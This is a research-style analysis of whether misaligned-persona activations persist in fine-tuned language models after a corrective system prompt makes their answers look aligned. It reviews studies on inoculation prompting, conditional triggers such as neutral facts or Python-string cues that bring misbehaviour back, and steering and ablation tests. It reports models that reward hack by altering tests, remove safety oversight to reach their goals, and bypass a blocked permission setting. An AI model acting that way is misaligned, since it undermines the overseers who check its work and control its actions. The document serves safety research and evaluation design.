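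Another option is to remove the vocabulary from the direction itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some reason to think this is possible. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" became more active in the lens. A separate probe for Python code, with the lens directions removed, responded strongly to real Python but hardly at all to this instruction. The model had represented the label without processing the code as Python.

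To try this with the medical model, the researcher could average the original model's activations on neutral sentences about malice, such as dictionary definitions, and subtract the average for similar sentences about other subjects. If w is the resulting vector at length one, the adjusted persona direction is

v′ = v − (v · w)w

The adjusted direction needs its own steering and ablation tests, because the removed part may have been what made the original direction drive misalignment.

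The results may also fit none of the columns. Suppose the two models have equal projections under the good-conduct prompt, but the prohibition raises the original model's projection by 2 points and the misaligned model's by 4. The words caused both increases, but fine-tuning doubled the model's response to them. The researcher should then test the medical model on other prompts that mention malice, including ones that do not forbid it, because the same words might bring back the bad advice when no instruction suppresses it.

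## What existing experiments have measured

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this directly by combining a misaligned fine-tune, a corrective system prompt and a validated persona direction. Some studies come close. Zhao and colleagues gave a safety prompt to a model trained to accept harmful requests, but their persona vectors measure how far a system prompt moves a model from its default character, not how misaligned the model is. Vetter and colleagues repaired a Llama model trained on bad medical advice by strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant, which cut misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%. This fix was applied at inference, but it added a direction rather than a prompt. Reading the misalignment features during this kind of steering would be useful preparation for the direct test.

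The most closely related experiments all measure a model's internals when its answers look aligned, but none uses a prompt to correct its behaviour. The answers look aligned because the training data contained little bad material, the test missed the bad behaviour, or a cue from training was absent.

### Activity before any misaligned answers

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples, varying only the share that were bad. With either insecure code or subtly wrong health advice as the bad examples, the toxic persona latent became substantially more active when only 5% were bad, though the models' misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

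An experiment on open-weight models found a similar gap between activations and behaviour. The experimenter mixed bad medical advice into good advice at shares of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Signs of misalignment appeared in the activations from 5%, but the best behavioural tests detected nothing until the share reached 50% or more.

A weak tendency toward misaligned answers, with nothing suppressing it, would explain these results more simply than the models hiding something. The latent's average activity can rise by any amount, but an answer counts as misaligned only if it crosses a threshold. Nadaf's steering of an ordinary model showed this pattern, with misaligned answers almost absent at the weakest strength and common at the strongest. If fine-tuning works in a similar way, a small amount of bad data would raise the latent's activity without producing any misaligned answers in a normal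 sample.

The same could happen under a corrective prompt. Suppose that the medical model starts recommending crimes only when its projection reaches about 7, and the prompt lowers its projection from 10 to 6. The model would behave well while much of the activity persisted, but the prompt would have weakened the tendency rather than merely hidden it. The log-probability margin could reveal this weakening.

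Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona latent was active in a model that had learned to reward hack, meaning that it earned a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work was checked. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that modified or skipped the tests, or hardcoded the expected results, and trained a comparison model on answers that did not cheat. Both models scored 0% on the core misalignment test, but the latent was more active in the reward-hacking model than in the comparison model. It was most active in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

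The 0% turned out to reflect the choice of test. On three further evaluations, the cheating model was substantially worse than the comparison model:

- It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have.
- It more often removed safety oversight when doing so helped it reach its objective.
- It more often invented facts about events after its training data ended.

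Activity in the toxic persona latent (#10) therefore gave some warning of misbehaviour that the standard questions missed, but the latent did not explain all of that misbehaviour. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made the model sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but did not increase false claims about tools. A different latent, most active on conversations in which one character deceives another, was the second most effective at producing false claims about tools. A researcher who sees high activity in latent #10 under a corrective prompt should test for several kinds of misbehaviour, including some that the latent does not directly cause.

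Both experiments measured misaligned-persona activity in a trained model answering ordinary questions, with no prompt to suppress the behaviour. They show that the latent can be active even when the model gives no misaligned answers on a standard test. They don't show whether it stays active when a prompt turns bad answers into good ones, because a prompt can change the activations as well as the answers.

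### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting gives a closer parallel, because a system prompt determines whether the model misbehaves. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples with a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested it without that prompt. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" replied in English when tested without the prompt, but still often in capitals.

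The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, reward hacking or unusual aesthetic preferences caused much less misalignment when the training prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

A less reassuring possibility is that the model might become as misaligned as it would have anyway, but learn to express this only when the prompt is present. Both accounts predict good answers without the prompt, so the answers alone cannot easily distinguish them.

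### Six models and one direction

A 2026 experiment compared activations across six versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The experimenter trained four of them on the same bad medical advice, changing only the system prompt in the training examples, and a fifth on correct medical advice. The sixth was the original model. All five fine-tunes used very small LoRA adapters.

The table shows how the models behaved on 41 non-medical questions with no added system prompt. The last column gives each model's position along a misalignment direction, rescaled here so that the original model is at 0 and the misaligned one at 100.

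| Model | Training data | System prompt in training | Misaligned answers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Bad advice | None | 37.4% | 100 |
| Evil-prompt | Bad advice | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% | 29 |
| Neutral-fact | Bad advice | Three neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% | 41 |
| Paraphrase | Bad advice | 2,500 rewordings of the evil prompt | 16.7% | 49 |
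| Correct-advice | Correct advice | None | 4.0% | 61 |
| Original | None | None | 3.7% | 0 |

The original model's 3.7% is the baseline for these questions and this judge, so the evil-prompt model shows no sign of extra misalignment. It also scored 75.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, about the same as the original model, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the result. The misaligned model's MMLU score fell to 69.4%.

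The neutral facts also worked to some extent, although they are unrelated to malice or medicine. Tan and colleagues had found that an irrelevant prompt did not protect a model trained on insecure code. But *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that strange system prompts during training reduce emergent misalignment, and that the resulting models misbehave when the prompt is present or when the question resembles the training data.

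The direction was the misaligned model's average activation at layer 24 minus the original's. Ablating it reduced misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9% and slightly improved coherence. Ablating a random direction reduced misaligned answers only to 21.1%. This difference is good evidence that something along the direction contributes to the misbehaviour.

The correct-advice model gave almost no more misaligned answers than the original, yet along this direction it lay 61% of the way from the original to the misaligned model. So most of the distance between the original and misaligned models along this direction may have nothing to do with misalignment.

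### What the choice of reference does to the result

The experimenter reported positions on a scale that runs the other way. If P(A) is the misaligned model's projection, P(m) that of the model of interest and P(r) that of the reference, the position is

[P(A) − P(m)] / [P(A) − P(r)]

A value of 0 means the model is as far along the direction as the misaligned model, and 1 means it has fallen to the reference. If all measurements are taken without a system prompt, the persisting share is one minus this value.

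With the original model as the reference, the evil-prompt model scores 0.71, so 29% of the misaligned model's excess activity seems to persist in it while its answers look aligned. With the correct-advice model as the reference, it scores 1.84, which puts it further from the misaligned model than the reference is and makes the persisting share −84%. Only the reference differs between the two calculations, so a researcher could choose the one that supports a claim of hidden misalignment or the one that supports a claim that inoculation left nothing behind.

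Neither the evil-prompt model nor the correct-advice model is quite right as a reference. Without its training prompt, the evil-prompt model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was taught. A judge scored how closely each model's answers to new medical questions matched that advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The misaligned model scored 0.765 and the evil-prompt model 0.048. Removing the prompt therefore seems to suppress much of what the model learned, which could include harmless effects of medical training as well as the bad advice. What the correct-advice model learned does not depend on a prompt in this way, so subtracting its activity may remove too much.

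A better reference would be a model trained on correct advice with the same evil prompt in every example, then tested without the prompt. It would match the evil-prompt model in subject matter and in the change of prompt between training and testing. If the evil-prompt model were still further along the direction than this reference, the extra activity would be much harder to explain away.

The other two inoculated models are less useful as examples of misaligned-persona activity during good behaviour, because they gave misaligned answers to about one in six or seven of the 41 questions. Only 0.4% of the neutral-fact model's answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned, so it would have seemed well-behaved if tested on those alone.

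### Restoring the training prompts

The experimenter then put each training prompt back and measured the activations again, subtracting those of a reference model given the same prompt. With the correct-advice model as the reference, the three inoculated models scored 0.50 to 0.53, about halfway back to the misaligned model's score. With the original model as the reference, they scored 0.36 to 0.45. The narrow bad advice also returned, with the evil-prompt model's score for it rising from 0.048 to 0.787, slightly above that of the model trained without a prompt.

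These results favour the view that the models learned to make the bad advice conditional on the evil prompt. Restoring the prompt brought the advice back in full, which should not have happened if the prompt had stopped the models from learning it. The experimenter also tested whether meaningful prompts left less activity than neutral prompts that suppressed behaviour equally, and found almost no difference. In the main analysis, the estimated effect was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to 0.039.

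Broad misbehaviour returned too, but the evil prompt alone was enough to produce it. With the prompt restored, the evil-prompt model gave misaligned answers to the standard eight questions 36.8% of the time, compared with 0.0% without it. The original model, which had never been trained on bad medical advice, gave them 39.7% of the time under the same prompt, so the 36.8% is not evidence of a hidden tendency.

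The neutral prompts give clearer evidence. They raised the neutral-fact model's rate from 0.4% to 22.6%, while the original model's rate was only 0.2%. A sentence with the opposite meaning, that Iceland has many mosquitoes, had the same effect. So did facts that were not in the training data:

| New system prompt | Neutral-fact model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| The Sahara was once entirely green | 23.8% | 0% |
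| Venus rotates in the opposite direction | 21.6% | 0% |
| Water expands slightly when it freezes | 23.3% | 0% |
| A standard piano has 88 keys | 17.3% | 0% |
| A longer statement about continental drift | 24.5% | 0% |
| An instruction to use complete sentences | 0.3% | 0% |

The original model gave between 677 and 797 answers under each prompt, so these zeros are reasonably precise. The model appears to have learned to misbehave after any statement of fact, although the contrast with instructions depends on a single example. Real system prompts are full of facts, such as the date or a product description, so a developer could trigger the misbehavior by accident. The evil-prompt model stayed at or below 0.3% when the experimenter tested it on new facts.

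A researcher could not have determined from the activations alone how much broad misbehaviour fine-tuning had added to the neutral-fact and evil-prompt models. With their prompts restored, both models' activations exceeded the correct-advice reference by about half as much as the misaligned model's did. Yet the neutral-fact model's misbehaviour rate was 22.4 percentage points higher than the original model's under the same prompt, while the evil-prompt model's was no higher. The evil-prompt model's extra activation could reflect the returning medical advice, or the prompt may already have pushed the original model close to its maximum rate of misbehaviour.

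The study is also limited to one base model, one dataset and one adapter design. The experimenter measured activations with restored prompts and ran the tests with new facts after seeing the first results, but had planned the regression and the comparison with the original model under the restored prompts in advance. The "no prompt" condition included Qwen's default identity line. The direction passed the ablation test, but an attempt to steer the inoculated models by adding it back failed because they became incoherent before reaching 50% misalignment.

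The largest difference from the direct test is that an inoculated model behaves well when a prompt is removed rather than added. It misbehaves when given text that resembles its training conditions and looks safe without it. The comparison is still useful because the models in both tests have weights that can produce bad answers under some prompts.

### A smaller study with an untested direction

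Kosaraju and Muramalla (2025), in *Does Inoculation Prompting Remove or Mask Emergent Misalignment?*, included the kind of reference point that the six-model experiment lacked. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on secure or insecure code, each with and without an inoculation prompt. They then projected each model's average change from the original onto persona vectors taken from the original model.

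| Training | Projection of the change | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | −2.9 | 86.67% |
| Insecure code | −1.2 | 96.67% |
| Secure code, inoculated | −10.5 | 97.33% |
| Insecure code, inoculated | −11.8 | 98.00% |

The model in the last row has the projection furthest from the misaligned direction and the highest attack success rate, which Kosaraju and Muramalla see as a contradiction. But the inoculated secure-code model moved almost as far, so most of the movement came from training with the prompt, regardless of whether the code was secure. The difference in attack success between the two insecure-code models (98.00% and 96.67%) is also not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

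The attacks were 150 harmful requests, and even the model trained on secure code complied with most of them. They test whether a model obeys harmful requests, not whether it gives bad advice in reply to an innocent question. The study reports no steering or ablation test of its direction. Its results are a good reason not to treat a low projection as proof of safety, but they are weak evidence about misaligned personas in particular.

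### Persona-switch models

In the trigger experiments by Su and colleagues, activation and behaviour both stayed near baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it. Responses with higher projections also received higher scores for evil.

The way they measured behaviour may help explain the close match. Instead of counting answers beyond a threshold, they calculated an average score from the judge's probabilities:

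score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the judge assigns to score s, from 0 to 100. If the judge gives equal probability to 0 and 20, the measure is 10. A slightly malicious answer can therefore raise the measure, even if it would count as aligned under a threshold. Wang and colleagues might have found a smaller gap between activity and behaviour with a graded measure like this one.

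Without the trigger, the models kept most of their ordinary safety behaviour. The versions trained to be evil still refused 95% of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-14B. With the trigger and a prompt that suited the evil character, the Llama version gave usable harmful instructions 89% of the time and the Qwen version 95%. In the Qwen model, only successful attacks with the trigger strongly activated the evil vector.

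The match may be weaker than it looks, because the projections partly reflect the text of the answers and the comparison combines answers with and without the trigger. One of the triggers, "persona: evil", also includes the name of the trait. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their persona-vector evidence is correlational.

Even with a perfect match, low misaligned-persona activity in a model that has learned when to behave well is only weak evidence that an instruction the model wasn't trained on would also lower that activity.

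### The reverse case, a good model with an evil prompt

Giving an ordinary model an evil prompt reverses the direct test. The prompt pushes a model with good trained tendencies to behave badly, so the question is whether internal activity belonging to the good character persists.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks and calculated how much it favoured each one. They then trained a linear probe to predict these values from the model's activations. Steering along the resulting preference direction strongly changed which task the model chose.

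They then gave the model 500 harmful tasks and harmless versions of them, each paired with a response that carried out the task. Under the ordinary assistant character, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. Under an evil character described in the prompt, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. If the assistant's preferences had persisted unchanged beneath the evil character, harmless tasks should still have scored higher.

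Some of the change came from the text itself. In a separate model that only encoded the content of the conversations, the gap also shrank under the evil prompt, from −3.23 to −1.01, but the scores did not change sign. The direction in Gemma therefore seems to reflect the active character's preferences as well as the text.

A prompt can leave part of a model's trained character in place. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the original Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, it accepted only 76.1% of them, so some of its tendency to refuse survived. Gilg and colleagues likewise found that probes kept a bias towards the character they were trained on.

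Their steering results also make a projection harder to interpret, because the same activity may have different effects depending on which character is active. Steering the model along the preference direction made the evil character more evil but did not measurably change how evil the ordinary assistant was. A persona direction that drives misalignment in the medical model without a prompt might likewise have much less effect under the corrective prompt, so the researcher needs to repeat the steering test with that prompt.

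### Where activation and behaviour come apart

The results differ partly because the studies used different measures of behaviour and different references. The table covers the experiments in which at least some answers looked aligned.

| Experiment | Why the answers look aligned | Misaligned-persona activity at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, data mixtures | Few bad training examples | Higher than before fine-tuning |
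| Wang and colleagues, reward hacking | The test misses the bad behaviour | Higher than in the non-cheating model |
| Six-model experiment, evil-prompt model | The training prompt is absent | Above the original, below the correct-advice model |
| Kosaraju and Muramalla | The training prompt is absent | Below the original, on an untested direction |
| Su and colleagues | The trigger is absent | Near baseline |

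Misaligned-persona activity and misaligned answers differ most clearly in the models trained on data mixtures, where no cue controls the behaviour. They match most closely in the persona-switch models, which were trained on both sides of the switch. Inoculated models fall between the two, and the result depends heavily on the reference used for comparison.

Changing the training method can also shift activation and behaviour together, without any change of prompt. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, the model became broadly misaligned and moved towards the persona direction, with a cosine of 0.17 for the smallest adapter. When they trained all the weights instead, the model did not become broadly misaligned and moved away from that direction, with a cosine of −0.10. Training on insecure code therefore does not automatically increase persona activity, at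 least in this model.

The results above don't settle what a corrective prompt would do, but an experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests which tokens and layers to examine. They took models trained under various system prompts and replaced the activations at one layer with those of the untrained model, either on the system-prompt tokens or on the tokens that open the assistant's reply. Learned behaviours that appeared only under their training prompt depended more on the system-prompt tokens, while those that spread to other prompts depended more on the opening tokens of the reply. The effects were largest in the middle layers.

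Those opening tokens remain when a developer adds a corrective prompt. The medical model learned to give bad advice without a special prompt, and this training affected its behaviour on many subjects, so if the same pattern holds, much of the fine-tuning's influence would be at these tokens. The activations there could persist even if the corrective prompt changed activations elsewhere. This is still a prediction for misaligned personas, because Zhao and colleagues ran the replacement test only on mentions of goblins and on reward hacking. Researchers could test it fairly easily by replacing the medical model's opening-token activations with the original model's while leaving the corrective prompt in place.

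### Measurements on frontier models

Developers have begun to measure related features in models they consider well behaved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, an automated system searched training transcripts for feature activity in the top 1% and found episodes of manipulation, security bypass and rule-breaking.

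*Section 4b*, another set of notes, describes a case in which features related to evasion and concealment became active as the model wrote a way around a blocked permission setting. These features resemble the ones a researcher would want to monitor in the medical model, but here they accompanied visible misconduct. The case shows that internal activity can help explain a bad action, but it doesn't show that the activity continues when the model behaves well.

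In steering tests described in the same notes, vectors for peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Vectors for careful, perfectionist personas also reduced destructive actions. We therefore can't tell from a vector's pleasant-sounding label whether increasing its activity makes a model safer.

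In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the model as well aligned and reports using SAE features and other interpretability methods in assessing it. The model is not a deliberately misaligned fine-tune under a corrective prompt, so the assessment does not directly test whether misaligned-persona activations persist under such a prompt.

Searching only the transcripts that most strongly activate a concealment feature also leaves out the most important comparison for persisting activity, which is how often the feature is active when the model is concealing nothing. A cut-off at the top 1% of a million transcripts selects 10,000 of them even if the model never misbehaves. To learn what the feature's activity means when a model seems honest, a developer would also have to read a random sample of ordinary transcripts and record that rate.

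## Testing whether a persisting activation marks a hidden tendency

To test for a hidden tendency, a researcher needs a definition that an experiment could show to be false of a model. A workable one is misbehaviour that returns under conditions the corrective prompt did not cover, and returns more often than in a reference model. If R(m, c) is the share of misaligned answers that model m gives in condition c, the tendency in that condition is

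T(c) = R(misaligned, c) − R(r, c)

where r is the reference model.

If the new condition is "no system prompt", T will be positive for the medical model whether or not the activation persisted under the prompt, because its weights still produce bad advice. So a persisting activation is evidence of a hidden tendency only if it predicts how much misbehaviour returns, or how little it takes to bring the misbehaviour back.

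Testing whether a persisting activation predicts misalignment requires more than one model under one prompt, because the activation has to vary between cases. A researcher could write 20 corrective prompts that all bring the sampled misalignment rate to zero, measure the persisting activation under each, and then weaken all 20 in the same way. If the prompts with more persisting activation fail sooner, the activation contains information that the sampled outputs did not. The same comparison works across several misaligned fine-tunes under one prompt. In both cases, the activation should also predict failure better than simpler measures, such as the log-probability margin or prompt length.

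### Evidence that activations predict a return

The nearest published result comes from models trained with inoculation prompts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of bad advice, always with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." After training, the 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious prompt restored.

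The test covered 18 system prompts, from "You give bad advice" to "You are an advisor". Each prompt's score was the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token before the response and the average activation on the training examples. Different questions were used to compute the scores and to measure behaviour. Prompts with higher scores brought back more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7B models and 0.77 in the 14B models. Similarity between the text of each prompt and the text of the training prompt correlated less strongly with misalignment, at 0.67 and 0.51.

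In a second experiment, the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters. Activations predicted its return with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while the correlations for text similarity were −0.24 and −0.19. Text similarity may have failed because prompts that forbid capitals are about the same subject as the training prompt, which asked for them.

These correlations are strong, but they don't fully answer the question about the medical model. Kwon and colleagues measured similarity to a training context, which may include much more than a persona. They also measured activations and behaviour under the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that activations under a prompt that makes the model behave well predict misbehaviour under a different one. And they correlated activations with the total misalignment rate instead of how far it exceeded an ordinary model's rate, although some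 of their prompts ask for bad advice outright, which could make any model misbehave.

Wang and colleagues could tell misaligned versions of GPT-4o from aligned ones using only the activity of their top latents on a single question. Questions chosen to elicit misbehaviour separated the models better than unrelated instructions did, so they are also better for measuring activity under a corrective prompt. However, the misaligned models were misbehaving openly, and recognizing them is easier than predicting which well-behaved model will fail later.

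### Weakening, contradicting or removing the prompt

The simplest test is to gradually weaken the corrective prompt. The researcher can delete its sentences one at a time, put more ordinary conversation between it and the question, or have the user contradict it ("you can stop being so careful now"). The researcher then records the smallest change that raises misalignment above the reference model's rate. Suppose one prompt leaves a persisting share of 40% and fails after losing one sentence, while another leaves 5% and still works after losing four. If that pattern holds over many prompts, the activation is a useful warning that a prompt may fail easily.

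Prompts with high persisting activation may also be vaguer or shorter than the rest, and vague prompts would probably fail sooner anyway. The activation would then measure how weak the prompt is, which is useful, but a word count might work equally well. Comparing prompts of similar length and detail helps to separate a hidden tendency from a weak prompt.

Contradicting the system prompt can also create the misbehaviour it was meant to reveal. In the six-model experiment, for example, an evil prompt misaligned the original model without any bad training. Every weakened or contradicted prompt therefore has to be tested on the reference model too.

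Rewording a system prompt can also introduce a new trigger for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt in every example. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers even under innocuous prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 did not, and neither did a version trained on secure code. A researcher who replaced a long corrective prompt with that sentence might think the weaker instruction had failed to prevent the misbehaviour, when the sentence had triggered it. Using several weakened versions with different wording makes this mistake less likely.

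### Adding cues from the training data

The second test keeps the corrective prompt unchanged and makes the conversation look more like the bad training examples. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment this way. The table shows their main results for models that looked aligned on ordinary questions.

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
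| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Request framed as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of "a road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |

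The fourth row qualifies one of the original findings on emergent misalignment, which is that it largely disappears when users in the training data ask for the insecure code for educational purposes. In GPT-4.1, some of the misalignment remained but appeared only when the prompt made an educational request. GPT-4o showed very little of this, giving misaligned answers 0.3% of the time under the same framing.

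Training on 10,000 harmless chats nearly removed the problem. Across three training runs, with 100 answers to each of eight questions per run, only about ten of the 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned, and they were concentrated in two of the questions. A researcher who sampled only 100 answers could easily have seen none.

Two changes to the training data also weakened the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they restored this prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on its own answers made little difference for Qwen3-32B. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.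 Some of that reduction had little to do with the reasoning, because the rate was still only 6.3% when the training data kept the empty reasoning tags but not the reasoning.

None of these models had a corrective prompt. To test the medical model with one, a researcher would keep the prompt in place and add a medical cue, such as a first question about a headache or a statement that the assistant works for a clinic, before asking how to make money quickly. If the model then gives bad advice more often than the benign fine-tune does, the prompt's correction did not extend to medical contexts.

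Some indirect evidence suggests that persona activity could predict the result. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a mixture with 5% insecure code was enough to raise the toxic persona latent's activity. Dubiński and colleagues report that 5% is also enough for misaligned answers to appear under the Python-string prompt. The latent may therefore have been detecting conditional misalignment that the standard questions missed. But the two groups used different harmless data in their mixtures, and neither appears to have measured both the latent and the effect of the cue in the same model. That experiment would be fairly easy for anyone with access to the latent.

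A cue can mislead by changing the task. Asking for a Python string might produce strange answers from any model, so the right reference is a model trained on harmless data of the same kind. Averages can also hide differences between questions. As the share of insecure code rose, GPT-4o's average conditional misalignment over all eight questions kept rising, but on the question about granting a single wish it fell at some point.

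A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the researcher may have tried the wrong cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a hidden Hitler persona with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" made some copies identify as Hitler 90% of the time and others never. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", a cue an evaluator would be unlikely to try, brought the persona back in some cases.

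### Ablating the direction with the prompt in place

The first two tests show whether misbehaviour returns. Ablation can show whether the persisting activity contributes to that misbehaviour. The researcher keeps the corrective prompt, removes the persona direction from the activations, and looks for a change in behaviour.

The outputs are already aligned, so ablation can lower the misalignment rate very little, and the log-probability margin is a more sensitive measure. Suppose that under the corrective prompt the margin is −25 for the medical model and −40 for the original model, and that ablation lowers these to −34 and −41. The gap between the models shrinks from 15 to 7, so about half of the medical model's extra inclination towards misaligned answers depended on the direction. If both margins had fallen by 9 instead, the gap would still be 15, and the direction would affect answers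 in any model without explaining how the medical model differs from the original.

Ablation could also leave both margins unchanged, which would suggest that the activity has little effect while the prompt is present. If ablation instead raised the medical model's margin, the direction might be protective, like the "evil" vectors that work as guardrails.

A more direct test combines ablation with a cue. If a medical cue makes the model give bad advice despite the corrective prompt, there is plenty of misbehaviour to measure, and the researcher can repeat the test with the direction ablated. If the model then gives bad advice less often, that would link the direction to the failure.

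This ablation test can miss an effect, because misbehaviour may depend on several directions. Ablating the persona subspace in Nadaf's finished misaligned model left most of the misalignment in place. If ablating one direction changes nothing under the system prompt, the result doesn't rule out a hidden tendency that depends on other directions.

The ablation test can also produce a false positive. A persona direction may overlap with directions that the model uses to follow its system prompt, so ablating it could stop the corrective prompt from working and cause the bad advice to return. To check for this, the researcher can test whether the ablated model still follows a harmless system prompt instruction, such as "answer in two sentences".

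### Comparing steering doses

A model with a hidden tendency to misbehave should do so under weaker steering than a model without one. With the corrective prompt in place, the researcher adds the persona direction to the model's activations at increasing strengths and records the lowest strength at which misalignment clearly rises. The researcher repeats the test on the benign fine-tune and the original model for comparison.

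Nadaf used a test like this to find out whether editing a model's weights had removed a persona or only suppressed it. The edit replaced each of six weight matrices W, from three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with

W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W

where the columns of U span the persona subspace and I is the identity matrix. After the edit, those six matrices could no longer write anything into the subspace. Nadaf then steered the edited and unedited models at five strengths from 0 to 0.30 and measured the log-probability margin on 75 questions. The onset dose was the lowest strength that raised the margin by at least 4 from the same model's unsteered value.

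The onset dose was 0.15 in both models, and the edited model responded slightly more strongly, with a slope 1.21 times as steep (95% interval 1.12 to 1.37). If the edit had removed the persona, the edited model should have needed a higher dose and responded less to each increase. Steering the edited model with a random direction had almost no effect.

Nadaf also re-extracted the persona directions from the edited model to check whether the persona had moved elsewhere. About 97% of the new structure lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. The model's many other layers that write to the residual stream could still put the same pattern there. The structure re-formed only in the activations, not in the weights.

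The experiment is a good model for the medical case, but its result is limited because Nadaf edited the original model, which had never learned to misbehave, and scored fixed answers instead of sampling new ones. The doses were also 0.075 apart, so the test could have missed a small change in the onset. Nadaf also tried an inoculation-style prompt on the edited model without steering. According to the main text, the margin crossed the 4-point threshold, but according to the appendix, it did not, so it's unclear whether a prompt alone brought the tendency back.

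A different edit also failed on three published fine-tunes that really were misaligned. Nadaf deleted the part of each fine-tune's weight change that lay in the persona subspace. That part made up only about 0.3% of the change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce the broad misalignment in any of the models. Both edits used the same method to translate a direction in the activations into a change to the weights, and a better method might work.

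The medical model could have a lower onset dose simply because its projection starts higher. Suppose that under the corrective prompt the projection is 6 in the medical model and 4 in the original, and that both misbehave once it reaches 7. Steering then has to add 1 in the medical model and 3 in the original. The persisting activation matters in this case because it leaves the medical model with a third of the original model's safety margin. But suppose the medical model starts misbehaving only after steering adds 5, at a projection of 11. The corrective prompt must then have changed how the model responds to the direction, and a projection of 6 is less worrying than it seemed. Researchers should therefore report both the dose and the projection at which misbehaviour begins.

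### Why steerability alone proves little

The dose test depends on comparing models, because researchers can steer almost any model into some kind of bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues tried to steer two ordinary open models, which nobody had fine-tuned to misbehave, towards 53 traits. In Qwen3-8B, 16 of the 19 general traits were weak or absent by default but grew stronger with steering, with some of the largest increases in hallucination and sycophancy. Nadaf also misaligned an ordinary model by steering it. Steering the medical model into recommending robberies therefore does not, on its own, distinguish it from the model the developer started with.

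Steering a model toward a well-meaning persona can even make it give unsafe responses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models 25 personalities, once by describing them in the system prompt and once by steering, and counted the unsafe responses to harmful requests. With a highly conscientious and agreeable personality, Llama-3.1-8B responded unsafely to 3.8% of requests when the personality came from the system prompt and 81.8% when it came from steering.

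Li and colleagues had adjusted the steering strength so that the personality came across as strongly as it did with prompting on harmless questions, so the difference in that comparison wasn't simply due to steering being the stronger intervention. With the same matching, the model gave fewer unsafe responses for another personality when steered (29.5%) than when prompted (41.4%). When steered toward the conscientious persona, the model also wrote coherent, organized answers to the harmful requests, so garbled text doesn't explain the result.

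Their partial explanation is that, in this model, the direction for conscientiousness points away from the direction for refusing requests, so adding the conscientiousness vector reduces refusal. The system prompt describes the same personality without pushing the activations in that direction. An evaluator who saw only the steering result might conclude that Llama's conscientious persona hides a dangerous character, when the vector had mainly weakened the model's refusals.

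Models also differ in how easily steering makes them respond unsafely. Averaged over the personalities, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses 61.8% of the time when steered and 17.3% when prompted, while Gemma-3-27B gave them 10.8% of the time when steered and 31.6% when prompted. A low onset dose in Llama and a high one in Gemma might therefore reflect differences in architecture or training unrelated to a misaligned persona. The medical model's onset dose is meaningful only when compared with those of models built on the same base model.

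### Retraining briefly

The last of the five tests measures how quickly misbehaviour returns with further training. The researcher would train the medical model on a small amount of bad advice, with the corrective prompt included in every example, and count the examples needed before it misbehaves under that prompt. The original model and the benign fine-tune would go through the same training. If the medical model fails after 50 examples and the benign fine-tune after 500, the prompt gave the medical model only weak protection against misbehaviour.

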